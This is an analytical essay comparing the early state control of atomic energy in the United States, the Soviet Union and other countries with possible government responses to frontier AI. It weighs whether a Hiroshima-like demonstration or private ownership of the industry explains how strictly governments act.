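Scientists in several countries knew about fission by early 1939, and over the next few years they asked their governments to look into its military uses. None of those governments had seen an atomic explosion, and only the United States made an all-out effort.

In February 1942 the physicist Werner Heisenberg told a group of German officials that uranium could yield "an explosive of quite unimaginable force", a phrase Noll (2013) uses as the title of his paper on Heisenberg's role. Around the same time, according to Wellerstein, the army's weapons office judged a bomb technically possible but decided against a major program to build one because of the cost, the risk and the time required, and because it expected Germany to win the war soon. Only a small reactor project remained.

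The Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* treats as decisive a June 1942 meeting at which Heisenberg expressed his skepticism to Albert Speer, the armaments minister. *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* says the meeting only confirmed an earlier decision, which fits Wellerstein's account better. Some of Heisenberg's defenders have suggested that he held the program back on purpose, and some of his critics have suggested that he misunderstood the physics. Walker (1990), in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*, rejects both the claim that it was not a weapons program and the claim that the German team was incompetent. Either way, Heisenberg firmly believed the forecast. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016) recounts that when he heard about Hiroshima as a prisoner in 1945, he at first refused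 to believe that the weapon was nuclear.

Japan had two small projects. The army authorized one in April 1941 under the physicist Yoshio Nishina, whose team concluded that a bomb was possible in theory but not in practice, according to the Nuclear Museum. A navy committee met between July 1942 and March 1943, then disbanded. It thought that the United States was probably working on a bomb, but that neither the Americans nor the Germans could finish one during the war, and that Japan would need ten years. When the navy approached another physicist, Bunsaku Arakatsu, he also doubted that a bomb could be ready in time, and officers told him it could be used in the next war.

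The best evidence that a rival's program is not enough to cause alarm comes from the Japanese navy. Its committee suspected that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb but saw no reason to rush, because it expected them to fail.

In February 1941, the Soviet physicist Viktor Maslov wrote to the defense commissar urging him to start a military program, but leading Moscow scientists opposed the idea. Evidence about other countries changed official opinion. Soviet leaders had assumed that such a weapon was a distant prospect until spies reported on the British and American work, as Högselius and Klüppelberg explain in *Bomb Geographies*. Georgy Flyorov, a young physicist in the army, reached the same conclusion after noticing that Western scientists had stopped publishing on fission. Their voluntary silence may have misled the Germans, but Flyorov inferred from it that their work was now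 secret and wrote to Stalin in 1942.

The program that followed was modest. Igor Kurchatov, its scientific director, wrote to the secret police chief Lavrenti Beria that the state of uranium work was "completely unsatisfactory" despite improvements in 1943 and 1944. Stalin had known about the American project for years but ordered a crash program only after Hiroshima, which is evidence that fear of a rival is not always enough.

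Britain is the clearest case of a government that believed an atomic bomb was feasible and feared a German one but lacked the resources to build its own. It was fighting for survival, so it reluctantly accepted American leadership and sent its scientists to join the Manhattan Project.

| Country | Did officials expect a bomb in time for the war? | Did they fear a rival's bomb? | Did they have resources to spare? | Wartime effort |
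|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, from late 1941 | Yes, a German one | Yes | All-out |
| Britain | Yes, from 1941 | Yes, a German one | No | Research, then a share in the American project |
| Germany | No | Not enough to change the decision | Few | Small |
| Japan | No | Little, since the navy expected rivals to fail | Few | Small |
| Soviet Union | Unclear | Yes, after spies reported Western work | Few during the German invasion | Small until Hiroshima |

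The United States was the only country where all the answers favored a large program. Five countries in one war are too few to say how much each condition mattered, and the conditions aren't independent. Officials who are short of steel have a reason to find a bomb impractical, and officials who expect a bomb to work will worry more about someone else building it. Even so, belief in feasibility seems to have come first. American officials heard about German uranium research in April 1940 but did little until they received the British estimate.

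Wellerstein thinks the American decision was improbable. Roosevelt got all his information from Bush and approved the program, apparently without consulting any outsiders. Wellerstein argues that if more people had shared in the decision, they might easily have delayed or rejected it. Fear of a rival was enough in 1942 partly because so few people had to be persuaded.

### What a defender of the demonstration thesis can answer

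The obvious reply is that a world war had already suspended normal politics, so Roosevelt didn't have to persuade a country at peace that it faced an emergency. In June 1940, with France about to fall, Bush needed less than ten minutes to get Roosevelt's approval for a new national research committee. By the end of 1942 the government was spending so heavily on the war that the bomb was a modest addition. In the end the bomb cost less than the B-29 bomber, and less than 1% of the total for the war.

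This narrows the thesis to governments that are not already at war, so the Manhattan Project can't refute it. Roosevelt authorized a serious investigation two months before Pearl Harbor, but he withheld permission for production until the country was fighting. War alone doesn't explain the American choice, though, since the other four countries were also at war and chose differently. The American restrictions on chip exports in 2022 are a better test of whether rivalry can produce strict controls in peacetime.

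The discovery of fission in 1938 was only a partial demonstration. A defender might count it as a decisive one, since scientists everywhere could repeat the experiment and no serious government would have paid for an atomic bomb without it. But it showed only that uranium atoms split and release energy. It did not show whether anyone could separate enough uranium-235, whether the material would explode before blowing itself apart, or whether any of this could be done before the war ended. German, Japanese and American experts all accepted the result but disagreed about the prospects for a bomb.

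The first chain reaction is a better candidate because it came 26 days before Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants, but Gosling's chronology is evidence against it. The committee in charge had decided in November to skip pilot plants and build at full size, and Groves gave DuPont its instructions before Fermi's experiment succeeded. The experiment produced only half a watt of power at first, and it did not show whether the plants to separate uranium-235 would work.

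So this reply does little to defend the thesis. If "demonstration" includes a laboratory result whose military significance experts still dispute, then almost any new technology has had one, including AI, and the thesis would no longer explain why governments treat only some technologies like the bomb.

The strongest reply is that an executive can mobilize in secret without public consent, whereas a lasting peacetime regime needs a law. Bush told Roosevelt in December 1942 that defending the budget before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy" (Wellerstein 2013, *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*). The early money therefore came from funds Roosevelt could spend at his discretion. Later the War Department drew on broad military appropriations and told a few congressional leaders what the money was for.

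Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, described how this worked in his *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945), written that February. He had asked a House subcommittee for permission to move more money to the project. He told its members that $1.2 billion had already gone to it and declined to answer several other questions, and they did not object. But Congressman Albert Engel, who served on another appropriations subcommittee, threatened to demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson told him that it had been indiscreet even to dictate a letter on the subject to a stenographer. He then recommended showing Engel rough figures for the project's spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy him "for the time being".

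Congress thus paid for the bomb without judging whether the threat justified it. The problem described in the previous section, of senators staying silent while each waits for the others to speak, did not arise in 1942 because nobody asked them. The government could not have kept Congress out of the decision indefinitely. Patterson reported "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress while the war was still on, and Wellerstein found in his research on nuclear secrecy that most participants expected the secrecy to be strictly temporary. There was also little planning for peacetime. In May 1945 the Secretary of War appointed a small committee, which prepared a bill for domestic control, but the postwar Congress rejected it almost immediately.

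This reply limits the thesis to permanent legislation, and nothing in the wartime record refutes that narrower claim. But the claim matters less in practice, because the plants, the workforce and the habits of secrecy already existed when Congress voted in 1946. It is easier for a government to ask its legislature to keep a system it has already built in secret than to ask it to create one.

Roosevelt also had an advantage that no leader has with AI, because he was creating an industry and so had no existing owners to fight or customers to disappoint.

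## The case that ownership and everyday use explain the difference

Roosevelt was free to build an atomic industry from nothing, which suggests another explanation for why governments have treated AI more gently than nuclear weapons. Private companies already own AI and much of the public uses it, so even a terrible shock might lead only to regulation. On this view, the lack of a demonstration like Hiroshima matters much less than who builds AI and how people use it.

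### One customer or a billion

The US government paid for the plants that made the atomic bomb and was the only customer for it. Private investors have financed most of AI, and more than a billion people now use it. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) report that companies built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023, while governments built two. In *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, Poneman (2024) argues that it is too late for a government monopoly on AI because the main developers, the intellectual property and the investment are all private.

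The expertise is mostly private too. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found it concentrated in a handful of companies, with the government trying to catch up. Private expertise alone doesn't rule out state ownership, since contractors ran the government's atomic plants. But an opinion article in the South China Morning Post argues that Washington, which owned its nuclear technology, is now renting AI.

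Shareholders and customers may be a bigger obstacle to nuclear-style control of AI. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. The contrast with AI is fair, but it is mainly an argument against stopping AI. A government could buy the leading companies at the market price and keep selling their products. The damage would come if officials ran the companies badly or cut off customers to protect secrets, and nuclear-style control would push them toward cutting off customers.

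Governments can also more easily take over a technology that has one dangerous use. Klyman and Piliero note that a country can run nuclear power plants without enriching uranium to bomb grade, so peaceful and military work are fairly easy to tell apart. AI has no similar dividing line, since a model that helps scientists make new drugs might also help a terrorist make neurotoxins. A government that wanted to take over only the dangerous part of AI would have trouble separating it from the rest.

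### Uranium and files

Bomb material is scarce, and inspectors can count it. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no equivalent input. Chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced ones into China, and better algorithms can make up for some of the missing hardware. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them. Klyman and Piliero add that once a company publishes the weights, it can do very little to stop their spread, and users can cheaply remove the safeguards.

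This part of the case is weaker than it looks. Chips are still physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, so several proposals in Hatz's review would control them. In one of the works she reviewed, Sastry and colleagues concede that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that the release of model weights has no nuclear parallel. In another, Baker argues that governments could make an AI treaty about as easy to verify as past nuclear agreements if they prepared early. The ease of copying is also a reason to act soon, while the weights of the best models are still in a few companies' data centers.

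In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) thinks the nuclear comparison holds on one point. An American president can order a nuclear strike alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. But unlike nuclear weapons, which kill directly, a model causes harm later, through the people who misuse it. She quotes two other experts who wrote that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to the public release of such a technology.

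If release is the dangerous step, a government can require a license for it and leave the company in private hands. But Gibbons's worry about individual executives could also support a takeover, since some people will want the state to make those decisions instead.

### Power that comes from spreading

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has developed the strategic side of the ownership view. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe 2021) distinguishes narrow technologies such as nuclear weapons from general-purpose ones such as electricity. A general-purpose technology keeps improving for a long time, has varied uses in many industries, and brings most of its benefits only after other things change around it. For example, factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and saw large gains only after they redesigned the whole plant so that each machine had its own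 motor.

Armed forces benefit slowly from such technologies and depend on civilian industry to do so. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to adopt it fully, because senior officers thought it threatened their authority at sea. The Russian military sponsored research, trained scientists and bought more electricity than anyone else in the country, but Russia had too few electrical engineers and no leading electrical companies. In 1914 the Germans intercepted detailed Russian marching orders and captured 100,000 men at the Battle of Tannenberg. Russian submarines came much closer to matching British ones, because a submarine fleet needed only a small group of specialists.

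If AI is like electricity, a state monopoly could weaken the country that adopted it. A government might take over every leading AI company and still fall behind a rival whose factories, hospitals and army units all used AI well. Keeping the bomb from American businesses in 1946 did not weaken the United States in this way.

But AI may not be that much like electricity. Ding and Dafoe suggested that its largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s, a forecast that already looks slow. The AI Frontiers article also treats AI's strategic value as gradual, but concedes that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting lead. In that case, owning the most advanced system would matter more than spreading ordinary ones.

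### When licensing beats a takeover

Whether a big enough shock would outweigh all these costs depends on what else the government could do. Suppose officials believe that an AI disaster would cost $10 trillion and that taking over the industry would halve the chance of one. A takeover that cost $20 billion would be worthwhile once the chance of disaster passed 0.4%, but one that cost $2 trillion in lost services and slower growth would require a chance above 40%. A frightening event might well raise their estimate above 40%.

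If they could instead license the companies for $100 billion and reduce the chance of disaster by 40%, no shock could make a takeover the better choice. Even if disaster were otherwise certain, a takeover would cost $1.9 trillion more than licensing and prevent only another $1 trillion in expected damage. But if licensing reduced the chance by only 10%, a takeover would be better once the chance of disaster without either policy passed 47.5%.

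These figures are invented, but they show that the ownership view holds only if officials also believe they can make licensed companies almost as safe as state-owned ones. What a shock reveals may therefore matter more than its size. An attack using an unlicensed model would strengthen the case for licenses, while one using weights stolen from a licensed company would strengthen the case for a takeover.

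### What Congress opened in 1954

Atomic energy offers a test of the ownership view because the technology gained new uses. In 1946 it had almost no commercial value. By the early 1950s companies were interested in nuclear power, and critics complained that the 1946 law limited private business, overemphasized military work and kept too much secret, according to the encyclopedia entry *Atomic Energy Act*. *Reactor Development*, a government report from the period, records that officials had redrafted a bill to admit industry by November 1953. Eight groups of companies were already studying reactor technology, and the number later rose to twelve. President Dwight Eisenhower sent Congress his recommendations in February 1954 and signed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* on 30 August.

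In *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, Eisenhower (1954) gave eight years of "great progress" as the reason for a new law. He wanted private industry to relieve taxpayers of the cost of commercial nuclear power, and he wanted to give allies information they needed for their defense. He named no event that had made atomic energy seem less dangerous. Recent events had made it seem more dangerous, since in March 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test had sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

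The new law let companies own and operate reactors under license and use the government's nuclear fuel in them. It also gave them broader patent rights. But companies still could not make atomic weapons, and the government owned all plutonium and enriched uranium until the law changed again in 1964. Data on weapons, on the production of bomb material and on its use for energy stayed secret unless the Commission declassified them. If Congress declared a war or national emergency, the Commission could suspend licenses and take its fuel back.

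This division fits the ownership view well. Congress opened the part of atomic energy that had private customers and kept control of the part whose only customer was the state. A falling sense of danger can't explain the change, because atomic weapons had become far more powerful since 1946.

The test is limited, though, because companies in 1954 were asking to enter an industry rather than resisting the loss of one. By then the government also had enough uranium for its weapons, and it had less to hide because other countries had their own atomic programs. A defender of the demonstration thesis can add that it is about how strict controls begin, and that within a year of Hiroshima Congress had created most of the controls it kept in 1954.

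The Act also shows that licensing and nuclear-style control can overlap. A license requirement for private work is one of the six markers, and the United States still met that marker after 1954, along with the markers for secrecy, materials and a dedicated agency. A law requiring licenses for frontier AI would also meet the marker for private work, but it could leave the others unmet.

### Railroads, steel and stolen weights

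Private ownership and everyday use haven't always protected an industry from government takeover. President Woodrow Wilson took over the American railroads in December 1917, though they had many shareholders and much of the country depended on them. The government returned them in 1920. President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War, but the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no authority to do so without Congress. A government at war can evidently override private ownership, but neither seizure led to a permanent government monopoly.

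Peacetime examples mostly support the ownership view. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that electricity, steel and computing are all essential to war, yet governments mostly remain customers for them. Exceptions include Britain and France, which nationalized their electricity industries after the Second World War, but mainly for economic reasons.

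A reader replying to the LessWrong copy of *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that AI differs from electricity because a rival can steal its hardest part. A company may spend billions of dollars training a model, but a thief needs only the file of weights. A government worried about theft has reason to guard that file. Drawing on forecasts by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, the reader expects researchers' knowledge to become a state secret as well, and the researchers to end up in something like a new Manhattan Project.

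This is a serious objection, because the more commercially valuable a model is, the more a rival gains by stealing it, and that is a reason for state control. But a government can protect weights without owning them. It could require secure data centers and vetted staff, much as it does with private defense contractors.

Hostility to the owners of AI companies could also lead a government to take the companies over. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) wants the American left to call for nationalizing AI companies, which he sees as embedding themselves in the security state. Such a movement might succeed without a new demonstration of what AI can do, if enough voters came to resent the companies.

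Who owns a technology may depend on how early a government becomes alarmed about it. The atomic industry belonged to the state because Roosevelt feared a German bomb before companies had any reason to invest in one. No government was comparably afraid of AI in the early 2010s, so companies built it. Even if private ownership now hinders state control of AI, the lack of early alarm may be the reason AI is privately owned.

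Scholars often give both explanations at once. The differences between AI and nuclear weapons that recur in Hatz's review include the dominance of private industry and the lack of a consensus like the one after Hiroshima. Klyman and Piliero emphasize private development, but they also note that AI "has not yet caused mass deaths" and describe nuclear governance as a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Hatz argues that the comparison is useful despite such differences, since it is worth knowing that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. She is right, but a list of differences can't show which of them caused governments to act differently.

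### What each view predicts

The strong form of the demonstration thesis predicts a state takeover after a large AI shock, while the ownership view predicts licensing and partnership with companies. The six markers make this contrast more precise.

| Marker | If the demonstration thesis is right | If the ownership view is right |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy imposed by law | The government classifies frontier research | Companies keep their own secrets and report some of them to the government |
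| State control of key materials and production | The government owns the largest data centers and the weights | Companies keep both, under security rules |
| A dedicated agency | It directs the building of models | It tests models and licenses companies |
| Vetting of personnel | All frontier researchers need clearance | Only staff in sensitive posts need it |
| A ban or license requirement for private work | A ban on private frontier models | A license to train or release them |
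| Emergency-scale public spending | The government pays to build models | The government mainly buys services |

A program's name is little help in telling these outcomes apart. The order that created the Genesis Mission, an American science program launched in November 2025, compared it to the Manhattan Project. But as the Hamiltonian Journal notes, the mission is a platform for government laboratories and has no mechanism for coordinating the private companies that build frontier models. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* describes a 2024 proposal for a project that would be a partnership, with the state leading and coordinating private efforts.

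Licensing after a minor incident would not be evidence against the demonstration thesis. Researchers therefore need to decide whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos model was a demonstration before judging the US government's 2026 response to it.

The two views also lead to different predictions about other cases. If ownership and use explain the difference, a government is likely to keep tight control of any AI system it paid for that has only a military use, even if nobody outside has seen it work. After a shock seen worldwide, countries without frontier companies are also likely to be more willing than the United States or China to ban private frontier models, because they have no owners to compensate and no industry to lose. The demonstration thesis gives no reason to expect that difference between countries.

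## What Hiroshima changed in Washington and Moscow

The Soviet Union is the strongest case for the demonstration thesis. By August 1945, Joseph Stalin's spies had been reporting on the atomic bomb for almost four years, and he had no shareholders to compensate or legislature to persuade. Yet that information was not enough to make him start a crash program, and the Soviet effort remained a small research project until two weeks after Hiroshima. The American case is weaker because, by the time of the bombing, the US government already had an atomic industry and the beginnings of a law to govern it.

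### Four years of warnings

The British MAUD report, which had persuaded American officials that a bomb was feasible, reached Moscow in October 1941. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview*, Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says Soviet leaders ignored it because the German army was advancing on Moscow and Beria suspected that the British spies who had supplied the report were part of a trap. According to Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, Stalin did not believe that any bomb could be so destructive and dismissed the first reports as a trick to divert resources from the war.

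Stalin approved an atomic research project in September 1942, and Soviet intelligence on the American bomb became very good. In early July 1945, Merkulov told Beria that the Americans were about to test a plutonium bomb (*Letter from the USSR People's Commissar for State Security*, 1945). He described its core, its initiator and the layer of explosives around them. He estimated its yield at 5,000 tons of TNT, a quarter to a third of the actual yield.

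The Soviet effort remained small despite what its leaders knew. In April 1944 Kurchatov's laboratory employed 74 people, 25 of them scientists. A year later only 565 people worked at the uranium mines, and donkeys carried the ore down from the Pamir Mountains. The official goal in 1943 was four tons of uranium salts a year, but Kurchatov's first experimental reactor needed about 50 tons of pure uranium, which would have taken the mines more than twelve years to supply at that rate.

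On 20 August 1945 the State Defense Committee (1945), the small wartime body that Stalin chaired, created a Special Committee under Beria to supervise all atomic work. A First Main Directorate under the Special Committee would run the laboratories and plants. The Special Committee could set the Directorate's funding and workforce, and the state planners had to find the resources. Nobody could ask about the work without the State Defense Committee's permission. The Special Committee had ten days to propose which institutes and factories it wanted to take over.

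*Handwritten notes by Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program* (Kurchatov, 1946) records Stalin telling Kurchatov that January to work "on a Russian scale" and not to look for the cheapest paths. That spring the government founded a weapons laboratory at Sarov, and the settlement disappeared from published maps. Holloway estimates that at most about 1,000 people worked on the whole project in early 1945. Official figures for 1951 show more than 600,000, about 200,000 of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe.

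In May 1945, Beria and Kurchatov had asked for a much smaller expansion of 400 people for Kurchatov's laboratory, which would have enlarged a project of 1,000 people by 40%. If the project had grown by 40% every year, it would have reached 600,000 people in about 1964.

This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of Hiroshima. Every atomic program has to grow enormously when it moves from the laboratory to the factory, and the American one did so in 1942 without an explosion to prompt it. But the Soviet project was not ready for that move in August 1945, because its leaders did not yet know where they would get enough uranium. They found the large deposits in East Germany only in 1946. Something other than technical progress must therefore have persuaded Stalin to start building an industry. Holloway (2004), in *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, dates the decision to the bombing.

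### Peace, Potsdam or Hiroshima

A rival explanation is that Stalin had been waiting until the country had the resources for a full-scale bomb program. Goncharov, Komov and Stepanov write in *The Russian Nuclear Declassification Project* that the country's resources "had been entirely directed" to winning the war. If so, the program may have expanded because the war ended, and it would be a coincidence that this happened just after Hiroshima.

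The three months between the German surrender and Hiroshima are a partial test of whether a shortage of resources was the main obstacle. A 1995 review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books dates the start of Soviet demobilization and industrial conversion to May and June 1945. Soviet leaders did expand the atomic project during those months. They set up a new uranium enterprise in Central Asia on 15 May, and a team of specialists found about 100 tons of uranium compounds in Germany. But they did not attempt a crash program, and the request for 400 people dates from this period. If resources had been the main obstacle, Beria and Kurchatov should have asked for much more.

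This is only a partial test because the Soviet Union was still preparing to attack Japan and had moved half a million troops to the Far East. Stalin signed the decree five days after Japan announced its surrender, so the news from Hiroshima and the end of the fighting reached him at almost the same time.

The end of the war helps explain how Stalin could pay for a crash program, but not why he put the bomb ahead of almost everything else. The war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet citizens and ruined the western part of the country. Soldiers coming home could have rebuilt its houses and railroads instead.

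Hiroshima's effect is harder to separate from that of the secret American test in July. At the Potsdam conference on 24 July, Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Three members of the Soviet delegation later recalled Stalin saying that the Soviet project would have to speed up. If their memoirs are accurate, spy reports and Truman's hint had already begun to persuade him, and the bombing only confirmed his decision. Hiroshima came 13 days after that conversation and the decree came 14 days after Hiroshima, so the events are too close together to tell the two causes apart.

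Holloway thinks that Hiroshima shocked Stalin. He has seen no document showing that Soviet intelligence knew of the plan to bomb Japan, and the explosion was more powerful than its reports had predicted. After the bombing, Stalin brought his own attack on Japan forward by two days, fearing that the war would end before he could claim the territory his allies had promised him. He also feared that the Americans would use their nuclear monopoly to dictate the peace settlement, though he didn't expect them to attack the Soviet Union soon.

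Stalin could act without knowing what other people thought, so he didn't need the common knowledge that a public event creates. Hiroshima mattered in Moscow because it was hard to dispute. Beria worried that the Americans or the British might have planted the information in his spies' reports, but they could not have faked the destruction of a city. He distrusted his own scientists just as much. When one of them showed him a piece of plutonium and pointed out that it was warm, Beria replied that the scientist could have heated it up.

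A government that distrusts its experts probably needs a more dramatic demonstration than one that listens to them. This may be why Roosevelt and Stalin needed such different evidence. Roosevelt trusted Bush's account of the British calculation. Stalin had better information about the American project in 1945 than Roosevelt ever had about the German one, but was much less inclined to believe it.

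Hiroshima changed how much the Soviet state spent on atomic energy and how urgently it worked. But the Soviet case cannot show whether a shock would make a government take over an industry from its owners, because Stalin's government already owned all industry.

### A law with a wartime draft

American officials began writing a peacetime atomic energy law before the public knew atomic bombs existed. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the War Department lawyers Kenneth Royall and William Marbury worked with the Interim Committee, a small group the Secretary of War appointed in May 1945, before and after the bombing. They could also draw on older plans. EBSCO traces the ideas in Truman's 3 October 1945 message to Congress to Vannevar Bush's wartime research office.

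That message supported the bill the lawyers had drafted, which Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson sponsored. It would have given a commission sweeping powers over atomic energy and set prison terms of up to ten years for breaking its secrecy rules. Groves, Bush and Conant told a House committee that only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic energy.

Supporters of the May-Johnson bill wanted Congress to pass it quickly, but many of the scientists who had built the bomb thought it would keep the Army in charge of their field. Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable, but Gosling describes complaints from their colleagues in Chicago and at Oak Ridge, the uranium-processing site in Tennessee. The Oak Ridge scientists had put up with secrecy during the war but wanted to exchange information freely again, according to a history from Y-12, one of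 the plants there. The scientists who opposed the bill and their allies in Congress campaigned so effectively that Truman withdrew his support.

Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut then took over the issue. He won approval for a special Senate committee, became its chairman and held daily hearings until 20 December, when he introduced his own bill. He wanted the commissioners to be full-time civilians and to have custody of the bombs instead of the Army. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes this first version as reflecting the views of the Manhattan Project scientists. The bill promised free circulation of basic science and a generous policy on releasing technical information. Groves objected to its weak security provisions and the small role it gave the military.

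The two sides were arguing about which part of the government should control atomic energy and how much scientists could publish. Neither proposed private ownership of the bomb plants, because the plants had never had private owners. By late 1945 both sides accepted a state monopoly, though they disagreed about nearly everything else in the law.

### What the spy scandal added

In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with documents about a Soviet spy ring. The Canadian government kept the defection secret until February 1946, when the story reached the American press and the police began making arrests. One of the spies was Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the Canadian part of the atomic project and given Soviet agents small samples of uranium.

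The news came while McMahon's committee was working on his bill. The committee turned a section on the "dissemination" of information into one on its "control", and restricted whole categories of atomic data. It also had to satisfy colleagues who wanted the armed forces to have more say, so the final law created a Military Liaison Committee, with members from the War and Navy Departments, which the civilian commissioners had to consult. The Senate approved the bill on 1 June, the House followed in July, and Truman signed it on 1 August.

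The scandal showed that the Soviet Union was stealing information about atomic energy, but it revealed nothing new about the technology's power. Congress responded with rules about information. Although the thefts had taken place under the Army's wartime secrecy, which was stricter than anything McMahon had proposed to abandon, members of Congress concluded that the country needed more secrecy rather than that secrecy had failed.

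The scandal helped people who already wanted strict secrecy rules win back what they had lost in the autumn. It probably did not create the demand for those rules, since the May–Johnson bill had included them and Groves had attacked McMahon's bill before the arrests. Supporters of the rules might have forced a compromise even without the scandal, so it may not have been decisive.

| Part of the 1946 Act | What best explains it |
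|---|---|
| Government ownership of bomb material and the plants that made it | The wartime project, which had built the plants with public money |
| A commission with wide powers | The wartime plans, which both bills followed |
| Civilian instead of Army control | The publicity that followed the bombing, which allowed scientists to campaign against the Army's bill |
| A ban on private weapons and licenses for other private work | Partly the bombing, which told every company and physicist that a bomb would work |
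| Strict secrecy by law | The wartime plans at first, then the spy scandal after McMahon had relaxed the rules |
| A military committee to advise the Commission | The spy scandal and continued pressure from the Army's supporters |

The wartime project had already met four markers. The 1946 Act added controls on private work and a firm legal basis for secrecy, and the bombing does not fully explain either change.

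Congress could not debate a secret weapon, so the bombing made a public law possible. Scientists and senators joined the debate and objected to the bill the Army's lawyers had drafted, which weakened the Army's position. The first political effect of the demonstration in Washington was to loosen the controls that officials had planned.

It is uncertain whether Congress would have created the monopoly without Hiroshima. The earlier draft of the law suggests that the bombing only sped up the process. But if the war had ended before the bomb was ready, the government would have had to ask a restless Congress to keep paying for a secret industry that had cost about $2 billion and produced no weapon. Some members would surely have wanted to close it. The bombing probably mattered more as proof that the industry was worth keeping than as a reason to write the law.

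### The plan for an international authority

Many of the people who helped create the national monopoly hoped it would be temporary. In early February 1946, Truman asked in *Letter to Senator McMahon* for a commission able to "carry out at once any international agreements" on inspection and the control of bomb material. The United Nations had just set up an Atomic Energy Commission to negotiate such agreements.

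That March a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, released a plan written by a panel of advisers led by David Lilienthal. The panel doubted that inspectors could police national atomic industries, because a plant that made fuel for a power station could also make material for bombs. It proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant, while countries could still use atomic energy for safe purposes. Any uranium enrichment plant in national hands would then break the rules, so inspectors would not have to work out its purpose.

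Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the UN commission that its members had come to choose "between the quick and the dead". Lewis-Jones opens his discussion of the subject with this line in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*. Baruch kept the international authority but added punishments for countries that broke the rules, and insisted that no great power could veto them. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the system was working.

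Soviet diplomats proposed the reverse order, with a treaty that banned atomic weapons and required countries to destroy existing ones within three months, and controls to follow. Each side was asking the other to take the larger risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines to foreigners and give up its program while the Americans still had bombs, while the Soviet plan would have had the Americans destroy their bombs before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing.

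In December the UN commission voted ten to none to approve a report based on the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved nothing, because the plan could not work without Soviet cooperation.

A better negotiator might have avoided the quarrel over the veto but would probably still have failed. The review in The New York Review of Books argues that Stalin would have rejected the plan even with the veto intact, because he strongly suspected the Americans of trying to make their monopoly permanent. On 21 June, a week after Baruch's speech, the Soviet government gave its new weapons laboratory until 1 January 1948 to have a first bomb ready for testing, according to the resolution that Goncharov and colleagues published.

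According to the Nuclear Museum, many American officials also would not accept handing atomic secrets to an international body, and the discovery of Soviet espionage contributed to the breakdown of the talks. The final version of McMahon's law prevented the government from sharing most atomic information even with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb.

The two governments also made little use of the months when opinion was most open. Holloway found it striking that between Hiroshima and June 1946 they did not discuss what the bomb meant for their relations. Their only exchange, in December 1945, was about creating the UN commission. Niels Bohr had wanted the Americans to approach Stalin before using the bomb and to treat it as a danger to everyone. Holloway once shared that view but came to doubt that either Stalin or Truman would have seen the bomb that way. He still thinks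 an open conversation at Potsdam might have left less bitterness.

### Humanity as the thing to protect

The scientists who wanted international control were attempting macrosecuritization, which means presenting something as a threat to all of humanity. Nathan Sears, an international relations scholar, wrote his doctoral dissertation on why such attempts fail. He compared the effort to control atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the negotiation of the biological weapons treaty from 1968 to 1972, and the response to AI since 2014.

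Sears argued that the outcome depends mainly on whether the great powers agree, since there is no world government to act for humanity. Some people tell leaders that the danger threatens everybody, so rivals should cooperate, while others tell them that the main threat is a rival gaining an advantage. He proposed that three conditions affect which view prevails: how stable the balance of power is, how much influence each view's supporters have at home, and what leaders themselves believe.

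All three favored the national account in 1946. The war had destroyed German and Japanese power, and the American monopoly on the bomb was bound to end eventually. The scientists had public prestige, but Groves ran the bomb program, and Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped to use the bomb as a bargaining tool. Truman was only half persuaded that the bomb required a new international order, and Stalin wanted a bomb of his own.

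The theory explains the failure well, though perhaps too easily, because an account's influence is hard to measure except by whether it prevailed. Rivalry can't fully explain the failure either, since the same two powers joined a ban on biological weapons in 1972, during the Cold War. But that treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it. Rivals may be more willing to promise restraint than to let anyone check it, and the atomic plan was designed to check it.

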